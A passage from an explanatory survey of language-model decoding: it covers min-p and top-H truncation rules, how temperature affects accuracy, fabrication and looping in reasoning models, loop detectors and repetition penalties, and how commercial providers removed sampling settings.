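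The new study applied temperature before cutting off unlikely words. At T = 1, stories written with min-p at 0.1 scored 7.57 for quality, close to plain sampling's 7.43 and somewhat above the 6.67 for top-p at 0.9. At T = 3, min-p scored 5.80, while top-p fell to 1.23 and plain sampling to 1.03. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that min-p beats the other methods mainly at settings where it scores worse than it does at others. They also think the diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at T = 2 should be 5.80, according to the published data.

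Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups compare the rules differently. Nguyen and colleagues fix the temperature and ask which rule does best, reasoning that users choose the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues ask how well each rule can do at any temperature. Both sets of results can be right. Min-p seems to limit the damage from a high temperature, which may help a novelist who wants unusual text, but someone who wants correct answers can turn the temperature down instead. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tables, Llama 3.1 8B gets 84.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 85.1% with the best min-p setting. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one benchmark and no model above 9 billion parameters, and they accept that new evidence could change their conclusions.

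### Entropy-based rules and top-H

Min-p looks only at the top token. If that token has a probability of 0.4, the cut-off is the same whether two strong rivals share the other 0.6 or hundreds of weak ones do. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, propose a rule that takes account of the whole distribution through its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Top-H computes the entropy of the full distribution and multiplies it by a setting, α, to get a limit. It then adds tokens to the pool one at a time, starting with the most likely. After each addition, it rescales the pool's probabilities to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. When a token pushes the entropy above the limit, Top-H removes that token and stops.

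The aim is to keep as much probability as possible within the limit. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove that finding the best pool is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Top-H instead approximates the best pool by adding tokens in order of probability. On 20 prompts, its pools held nearly as much probability as the best ones found by an exhaustive search of the top 15 tokens. The method adds about 4% to the time per token on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers set α to 0.4 because it gave the best balance of creativity and coherence on 50 test prompts.

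With that setting, model A's entropy is 0.613 and the limit is 0.245. Adding Sydney to Canberra would raise the entropy of the kept words from 0 to 0.436, so top-H keeps only Canberra. Model B's entropy is 0.845 and the limit is 0.338. Adding Canberra to Sydney would raise the entropy of the kept words to 0.681, so top-H keeps only Sydney, and the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. This can happen because the shape of a distribution shows how sure the model is but not whether its top answer is true.

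Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared top-H with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that three small models got right:

| Model | Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Top-p | 71.3 | 55.6 | 9.1 |
| | Min-p | 72.4 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| | Top-H | 76.0 | 72.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top-p | 67.9 | 23.8 | 2.7 |
| | Min-p | 48.9 | 58.0 | 13.7 |
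| | Top-H | 76.4 | 70.5 | 39.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Top-p | 81.4 | 67.3 | 7.7 |
| | Min-p | 82.0 | 77.1 | 60.9 |
| | Top-H | 83.2 | 77.9 | 60.2 |

Top-H came first in eight of the nine comparisons. Its largest leads over min-p were with Llama, about 27 percentage points at T = 1 and 26 at T = 2. (The paper's abstract presents the T = 2 figure as a creative-writing result, but it comes from these maths problems.) On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, top-H led in seven of nine comparisons, by smaller margins. With Llama at T = 1, top-p beat top-H by 32.8% to 29.2%. At T = 2, top-H got 28.8%, min-p 26.1% and top-p 23.9%. These gaps are weak evidence about which rule is better, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%.

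The Llama figures for min-p also look odd. Accuracy rises from 48.9% to 58.0% as the temperature goes from 1 to 1.5, when it would normally fall. Nguyen and colleagues report 82.2% for the same model and benchmark at T = 1 with the same min-p setting, above top-H's 76.4%. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the gap between the two min-p results, but top-H's big lead on this model could be due in large part to a weak baseline. Top-H's accuracy also falls by 20 to 37 percentage points between T = 1 and T = 2, depending on the model.

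## Measured effects of sampling settings on errors and invented content

In most experiments, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 barely affects how many questions a model gets right. Accuracy collapses at temperatures well above 1. Fabrication also changes little with temperature, and lowering the temperature reduces it in some models but increases it in others.

### Exams at temperatures from 0 to 1

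Guides to using language models often recommend a low temperature for factual work but rarely cite evidence. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested this advice on nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and maths, and ran every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam.

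Renze and Guven found no significant change in any model's accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. They tested higher temperatures only on GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell quickly above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent.

The models got most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which left few chance errors for a low temperature to remove. This helps explain why their average scores changed little with temperature. On two of the ten subject exams, GPT-3.5's scores on individual questions did change significantly with temperature, but its average stayed about the same.

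Renze and Guven's statistical test was not very sensitive, because it assumes a separate set of questions for each temperature and they used the same questions throughout. A hard question stays hard at every setting, so scores differ less between temperatures than they would with separate sets. This is visible in the study's nine p-values, each of which is the chance of seeing differences at least as large as the measured ones if temperature had no effect. With separate sets and no real effect, about one p-value in twenty should be above 0.95, but seven of the nine were. The study is good evidence against a large effect between temperatures 0 and 1, but it could easily have missed a small one, and most of the models did get slightly worse as the temperature rose.

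Grover got a similar result on arithmetic problems, where the model has to write the answer. Mixtral 8x7B, a mid-sized open model, got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at T = 1. OLMoE-7B's accuracy fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover attributes the difference to training, since OLMoE was the only one of the three models tested that had not been trained to follow instructions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single model that did poorly at every temperature.

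### Where performance collapses

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks and temperatures. The researchers ran 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9, and asked each question three times. The tasks tested six abilities, including translation, summarization and following instructions.

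The pattern is clearest in instruction following, where scores hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, then dropped abruptly. Scores for small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) dropped between 1.0 and 1.3, and those for medium models (6 to 13 billion) between 1.3 and 1.6. Scores for large models (40 to 80 billion) declined more moderately, between 1.6 and 1.9. Li and colleagues call the temperature at which the drop occurs the "mutation temperature".

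The table gives the relative variation in score across all seven temperatures for the most affected model in each group:

| Ability | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Summarization | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |

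Much of the variation in the table comes from the collapse at high temperatures, so a small model's translations may not change greatly between 0 and 1. Performance on some tasks was best above 1. Medium and large models wrote their most creative stories at 1.3, and their causal reasoning also improved slightly there.

Li and colleagues also built a program that predicts which ability a prompt needs and sets the temperature accordingly. On three language tasks, it raised the average score of Llama 3.2 1B from 25% at T = 1 to 49%. Llama 3 8B gained about one percentage point, and Mixtral 8x7B did not improve. Most of the small model's gain came from a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where its score rose from 20% to 50%. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the better temperature may only have stopped the model from giving unusable answers.

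Neither study measured fabrication directly. One used multiple-choice questions, where a model can choose wrongly but can't make up an answer. Li and colleagues scored summaries by how much of their wording matched an expert-written summary, so a summary could score well despite including an invented detail.

### Questions about things that aren't there

The largest test of temperature and fabrication is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Roig works for Kamiwaza AI and both designed the test method and ran the study.

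The method starts with a database of made-up entities and facts, which a program turns into documents using templates. The right answer to every question is therefore known in advance, so no human or AI judge has to decide it. Some questions ask for a fact in one document. Others require the model to count, add up or compare facts across several. The rest are traps that ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document omits. The right response to a trap is to say that the information isn't there, and Roig counts any specific answer as a fabrication.

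Roig tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 1 to 480 billion parameters. All 35 answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). The models processed 172 billion tokens in total, more than 99% of which they read rather than wrote.

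Roig then checked which temperature did best in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware:

| Measure | Best at T = 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining facts across documents | 51 | 39 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases, while one of the higher settings gave the least fabrication in 53%.

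These results are compatible because trap questions are only part of the test. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 traps. At T = 0, a model gets 72 ordinary questions right and invents answers to 6 traps, so it scores 72 + 14 = 86. At T = 0.7, it gets 70 ordinary questions right and invents answers to 5 traps, so it scores 70 + 15 = 85. The higher temperature makes the model less accurate overall but reduces its fabrication rate on traps from 30% to 25%.

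The ranking of possible answers may explain why the two kinds of question respond differently. If a model ranks an invented answer to a trap first and "not in the documents" second, it is in the same position as model B, and a higher temperature will sometimes make it give the right response. Questions that combine facts take many steps, and one unlucky draw can make the answer wrong, so a low temperature should help. A low temperature should also reduce fabrication if the model already ranks "not in the documents" first. DeepSeek V3.1 seems to be such a model. With 128,000 tokens of documents, it fabricated 7.7% of the time at T = 0 and 9.8% at T = 1.

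Roig overstates the result in concluding that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination "for the majority of models". A higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 48 of 90 cases, which is barely more than half, and the cases are combinations, so some models count several times. The comparison also sets three higher temperatures against one. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would give the least fabrication in only about a quarter of cases, or 22 or 23. It did so in 42. Unless a single higher temperature did best in nearly all of the other 48, T = 0 was still the setting that most often gave the least fabrication.

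The differences are also small. For 32,000 tokens, Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate combination of temperature and hardware, and its lowest fabrication rate across all combinations. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest difference is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricated answers to 49.5% of the traps at its best setting.

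Some of these differences could be noise. At T = 0, Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip.

### Choices that matter more than temperature

The choice of model affects accuracy far more than temperature does. At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy ranged from 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to 97.4% for GLM 4.5. A single model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, and rarely by more than 3. Exceptions included Llama 3.1 405B, which varied by 7.9 points. On questions that combine facts across documents, GLM 4.6 varied by almost 12 points at 128,000 tokens.

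Fabrication rates varied just as widely between models. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.2%, while the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the traps. Neither a model's size nor its skill at finding facts reliably predicted its rate. Llama 3.1 405B fabricated 26.5% of the time, and the much smaller GLM 4.5 Air 3.4%. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about nine in ten of the facts in the documents, but their fabrication rates differed by 46 points.

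Most models did worse with longer documents, and the median drop in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was about 10 points. GLM 4.6 declined the most, with its lowest fabrication rate rising from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, every model had a fabrication rate of at least 10% at every temperature. Giving a model only the documents it needs therefore looks like a better way to reduce fabrication than adjusting the temperature.

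The software that runs a model, such as vLLM, can matter more than temperature. At T = 0 and 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.4% of the time on NVIDIA chips and 14.4% on AMD chips. Roig suspects that the older version of vLLM on the AMD servers caused the higher rate, rather than the chips. The type of chip made little difference for the other models.

The wording of the instructions may also have a larger effect than temperature. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested three small models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It compared a plain prompt, a prompt with worked examples and a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. The choice of prompt significantly affected the scores of all three models, while temperature had a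 comparatively minor effect.

The prompt with examples did best on F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, but it averaged only 0.19 out of 1. A correct answer in different words can score badly, and the examples may have raised the score partly by showing the models what style of answer to give. The results are better evidence that prompts change the wording of answers than that they prevent invented content.

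Roig's documents describe made-up entities, but real documents often discuss people and places that appeared in the model's training data. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how much this overlap matters. They wrote 12 questions for each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. Then they made ten fictitious versions of each article, replacing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the structure and the reasoning needed to answer.

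All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 93.7% to 90.3%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the new names and numbers, scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the original answer, so the models were rarely repeating memorized facts about the original subject.

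A third of the questions could not be answered from the article. On the unanswerable reasoning questions, two models declined significantly more often when the names were fictitious, one declined significantly less often, and the other six showed no clear change. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that familiar names make models more likely to answer from memory when they should decline. If so, Roig's test could underestimate fabrication for documents about well-known subjects, but the evidence is too mixed to say so with confidence.

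### Endless loops at temperature 0

Roig found a stronger argument against a temperature of 0 in replies that never finish. Greedy decoding can get stuck repeating the same text because it has no random draw to break the pattern. Roig counted every reply that reached the maximum length without finishing. These are the percentages for some of the models with the most obvious problem:

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
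|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The 48-fold higher failure rate at T = 0 than at T = 1 highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from GLM 4.7, where about 26 replies in 1,000 failed at T = 0 and about one in 2,000 at T = 1. Llama 3.1 8B has a much smaller ratio, about 7, but a more serious problem in practice, because one reply in seven was unusable at T = 0.

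Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between accuracy, fabrication and loops. This seems sensible for long documents, since losing a reply is worse than losing a point or two of accuracy. There is less reason to avoid 0 for short documents. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature, although Llama 3.2 3B failed to finish 3.2% of its replies at T = 0.

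### How often current models contradict themselves

None of these experiments varied the temperature of the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, provides newer data on how consistently such models answer with temperature and top-p left at each provider's defaults. The study put 544 easy questions to 18 models, asking each question six times. More than half of the questions involve an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

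The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The original question in each group had to be one that at least three out of four people could solve. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Their strictest score is the chance that a model gives 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a group. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

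C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one in three. A single mistake therefore reduces the score for that question from 100% to 33%. The group's score is the product of the scores for its four questions.

| Model | One answer right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in a group right |
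|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions that it got right on only some attempts. Lower temperatures might reduce the second half, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

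The split doesn't exactly separate consistent errors from chance errors. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would fail all six times about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A model can also answer a question correctly on some attempts even though it ranks a wrong answer first.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, varied so little between attempts that a lower temperature could hardly make it more consistent. Giving it four attempts instead of one raised its success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least reliable, gained almost 15 points from the extra attempts. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that, among much smaller models, inconsistent errors became rarer as models grew but self-consistent errors did not.

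Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much working a model does before it answers. Raising it from low to the highest level increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance of getting all 16 answers right from 35% to 68%, but hardly changed Gemini 4 Neon's. In Tighidet and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the real articles rose from 90.8% at low effort to 94.3% at medium, then fell to 92.7% at high.

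Humanity's First Exam gives only limited evidence about invented content. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model recognizes that something did not happen or does not exist. When Kelly and colleagues tried out a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people they asked wrongly named a real treaty.

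## Reasoning models: loops at low temperature and the removal of sampling settings

At low temperatures, reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same text in their chain of thought. A higher temperature makes these loops rarer but doesn't remove their cause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stopped letting developers set the temperature on many of their reasoning models.

### How a loop forms

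A loop forms when writing a passage makes the model more likely to write it again. Suppose a model reaches the end of a step and can either repeat the step, with probability 0.6, or move on, with probability 0.4. If it repeats the step, it faces the same choice again, but the passage now appears twice in the text and the probability of another repeat rises to 0.8. On the next two rounds it rises to 0.9 and 0.95. At T = 1, the chance of repeating all four times is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 41%. At T = 0.5, it is about 64%. Greedy decoding repeats every time because repeating is always the more likely option.

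Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observed this growing confidence in real reasoning models and reproduced it in a small model that they trained to find routes through a network of points. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the model's probability of going back to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Ordinary training text may have the same effect if even a few documents repeat a passage many times, because a passage that has already appeared ten times in a row is likely to appear again.

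Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that a model predicting the next token gives most of its attention to the very first and most recent tokens, so once the recent text is all repetition, the model bases its prediction mainly on that repetition. In the loops they examined, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell to almost zero, which makes escape difficult even with random sampling. If the probability of repeating is 0.99, sampling at T = 1 leaves the loop about once in 100 rounds, and at T = 0.6 about once in 2,100.

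### Why written reasoning makes loops more likely

Reasoning models learn from written reasoning that often goes back over earlier steps, for example to restate a fact, check a result or start again. A model can keep doing this indefinitely without reaching an answer.

Duan and colleagues tested this with 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, including logic puzzles and square roots to hundreds of decimal places. Twelve open reasoning models got stuck repeating sentences in 4% to 45% of their replies, compared with less than 3% for eight other open models. Loops of repeated digits were about equally common in both groups.

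Pipis and colleagues measured loops on problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition. They counted a reply as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of replies, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated its training examples, looped in 4%. The models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of replies to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of replies to the easiest third.

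These results suggest that many loops begin where a model has failed to learn the right next step. Pipis and colleagues explain how with a simple formula. Suppose the training examples take an easy backward step with probability p and the correct forward step with probability 1 − p. If the model can't tell the correct step from n − 1 others, the best it can do is divide the forward probability equally among all n:

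probability of each forward step = (1 − p)/n

In the route-finding task, p was 0.3 and there were five paths to choose from, so each path would get a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back to the start keeps its probability of 0.3 and ranks first, although the training examples went forward 70% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

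A higher temperature helped but left the model inefficient. In a version whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model got 72% right at T = 1, and its answers averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. A different version had no hard step, but the model kept a slight preference for the same paths each time it returned to the junction. In that version, it got 44% right with greedy decoding and about 99% at every temperature tested above 0. Raising the temperature therefore seems to be a good remedy when the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, but not when they are badly wrong. Changing the training examples to favour paths not yet visited raised greedy accuracy to 100%, though this may be much harder to do for real reasoning.

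Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. In Duan and colleagues' data, the share of replies with loops falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but stays close to 30% at all three sizes of Qwen3 tested.

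### A compressed model at two temperatures

Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, studied loops in models that had lost precision through quantization. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes each token faster to produce. They reduced two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per parameter to 2, which leaves only four possible values for each stored number, and limited replies to about 32,000 tokens:

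| Model | Temperature | Right answers | Replies with loops | Replies reaching the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2-bit | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2-bit | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The scores at 0.6 match the study's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If the whole table comes from that set, the larger model's drop in looping is too big to be due to chance, but its 4.4-point gain in accuracy could be, since each figure comes from a single run. Both models get about 93% of the problems right at 16 bits, so the higher temperature recovered little of the larger model's lost accuracy and almost none of the smaller one's.

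### Detecting loops

The simplest loop detector counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Alimaskina and colleagues flag a loop when the same 20 tokens appear at least four times within the last 1,024. If the model has already given an answer, their software returns it and stops. Otherwise, it reruns the problem on the 16-bit model. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, but much of the gain came from rerunning problems on the 16-bit model.

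Another check is the compression ratio, the text's original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier copies, so a page of ordinary prose might shrink to half its size and a page of one repeated sentence to a few per cent. The ratio needs no choice of n, but it is less reliable on short texts, and a loop at the end of a long reply may barely change it. Computing the ratio over only the most recent text avoids the second problem.

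The crudest sign of a loop is a reply that reaches its length limit. This is easy to check, but by then the loop has used up all the allowed tokens, and a reply to a hard problem can reach the limit without looping. The check also misses replies that loop but finish before the limit. For the 2-bit Qwen3-32B at T = 0.6, the n-gram detector flagged 18.0% of replies but only 13.2% reached the limit, so at least 4.8% were flagged and still finished.

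All these checks can flag legitimate repetition, such as a song's chorus, rows of a table or the decimals of 1/7. They can also miss a model that repeats an idea in new words. In one case from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to arrange letters into two-letter words. It kept working out again that each word was a sorted pair, and only later began repeating one sentence word for word.

Duan and colleagues tried to catch this earlier stage. A classifier gives sentence i a score, xᵢ, based on the network's internal state, and the detector keeps a running total:

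Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text, so the total grows only while scores stay above normal. The detector flags a loop if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the exact repetition began, but it also flagged 24% to 34% of normal replies. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was 76% and the false alarm rate was 28%. At those rates, seven in eight flags would be wrong if only 5% of replies looped. The method seems better suited to triggering a check that takes little compute than to stopping a reply.

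### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A common version is

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − f × cᵢ − a × [cᵢ > 0]

Here cᵢ is the number of times token i has appeared, and the bracket is 1 if it has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty, f, applies each time the token appears, while the presence penalty, a, applies only once. In Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the presence penalty ranges from −2 to just under 2, and negative values encourage repetition.

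A frequency penalty can break a loop even under greedy decoding, because it grows until a different token ranks first. But unlike temperature, it can push a right answer out of first place. Suppose model A gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, and f is 0.5. If Canberra has already appeared four times in a long article and the other two haven't appeared, the penalty lowers Canberra's logit by 2, which multiplies its unscaled probability by exp(−2), or 0.135. After rescaling, Sydney has 48.7% and Canberra 35.1%, so greedy decoding picks the wrong capital.

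The penalty also affects commas, closing brackets, digits and variable names, which have to recur in mathematics and code. A small penalty does less harm but takes longer to break a loop. Applying it only to recent text, or only after a detector has flagged a loop, would limit this harm.

### How commercial models withdrew the settings

OpenAI restricted temperature with GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer Rajat Paharia explained in a forum thread about failing requests that only the chat version of GPT-5 accepted a temperature (Goldberg, 2025). The developer kevin-yauris had a similar problem with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling what chatbots discuss. The toolkit sent GPT-5 mini a temperature of 0.001, and OpenAI's server replied that the model supported only the default of 1.

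OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't use either setting with those two models.

Google withdrew the settings in stages. For Gemini 3, it strongly recommended leaving temperature, top-p and top-k at their defaults (1.0 for temperature). It then locked the temperature control for some models in AI Studio, its browser tool. A reply in the Google forum thread *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio* confirmed that this was intentional. Developers could still change the temperature through the API.

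Google deprecated all three sampling settings on July 21, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026). For these models, Google ignores any values developers send and warns that future generations will return an error. Frequency and presence penalties already cause an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the three sampling settings and both penalties.

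Anthropic also restricted sampling settings in steps. The developer lbesenyei reported that newer Claude models such as Sonnet 4.6 rejected requests that set temperature and top-p together. Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to a developer's summary of Anthropic's migration guide in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. The restriction probably still applies to Claude Opus 5.5, since Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes from Opus 5 and none restores the settings.

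### What replaced them

The main replacement is reasoning effort, which Google calls the thinking level.

| Model | Reasoning levels | Default | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | low, medium, high, xhigh | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low to max | medium | No |

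The effort setting changes how much reasoning the model writes, and therefore the cost and delay, but the software still draws each token at the temperature the company has chosen. More reasoning may lead the model to rank the right answer first, whereas temperature leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. But effort can't replace temperature for a developer who wants the top-ranked token every time.

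For more predictable output, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. These can exclude some answers or fix the format. For example, an instruction to reply with only a city's name should stop model A from adding a paragraph of history, but the model could still name Sydney.

Companies also offer structured outputs, which make a reply follow a schema listing the required fields and the type of value in each. Anthropic suggests them for developers who need valid JSON, a standard data format. A schema prevents malformed replies that a program couldn't read, but the contents can still be false, since "Sydney" fits a field for Australia's capital as well as "Canberra" does.

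### Reasons and objections

Google says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default settings and that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results", but its migration guide contains no measurements to support this. The explanation is plausible, because a model trained on answers sampled at one temperature may perform worse at another. The evidence on loops is also a good reason not to run a reasoning model at T = 0.

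This evidence is a weaker reason for removing the setting altogether, because most of it comes from small open models. On Duan and colleagues' loop-provoking tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped in only about 5% of replies with reasoning on, and neither looped on AIME problems or a broad set of graduate-level questions. But those tests used default settings, so they don't show how often the models would loop at a low temperature.

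Some developers objected that they had lost a control they needed. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one argued that longer conversations need a lower temperature and top-p, so the model was unsuitable for them. The measurements with long documents only partly support this. Roig found that T = 0 most often gave the best accuracy but also caused the most unfinished replies.

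In a blog post about Gemini 3.6 Flash, the developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that because Google ignores the settings without returning an error, an existing program keeps running after its developer has lost control of them. A company that had set T = 0 for repeatable reports might not notice until two reports differed. An error would disrupt the program more at first but would be easier to find. The change also affects people who want more variety, such as a team that asks for 20 different hypotheses and can no longer raise the temperature to get them.

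### Token probabilities and open-weight models

Some services return the probabilities of the tokens in a reply, usually as natural logarithms called logprobs. A probability of 0.8 has a logprob of −0.22, and a probability of 0.01 has one of −4.6. Developers can use logprobs to find the tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

OpenAI tells developers not to request logprobs from GPT-6 whenever reasoning is on, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return them. Google's API has offered logprobs for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. Google Cloud doesn't list this option among the settings to remove for Gemini 4, but that doesn't confirm that Gemini 4 supports it. Anthropic doesn't list logprobs among the supported features of Claude Opus 5.5. Without logprobs, an outside developer has to rely on detectors that need only text.

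Open-weight models have none of these restrictions. Anyone who runs one can choose its temperature, truncation rule and repetition penalty, and can read the probability of every token. Developers recommend settings but don't enforce them. For reasoning models, the recommended temperature is usually between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Qwen's developers recommend 0.6, which Alimaskina and colleagues used for their main experiments. Anyone using a temperature of 0 because of older advice on factual accuracy should probably raise it before giving a reasoning model long problems.

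## Decoding methods designed to reduce factual errors

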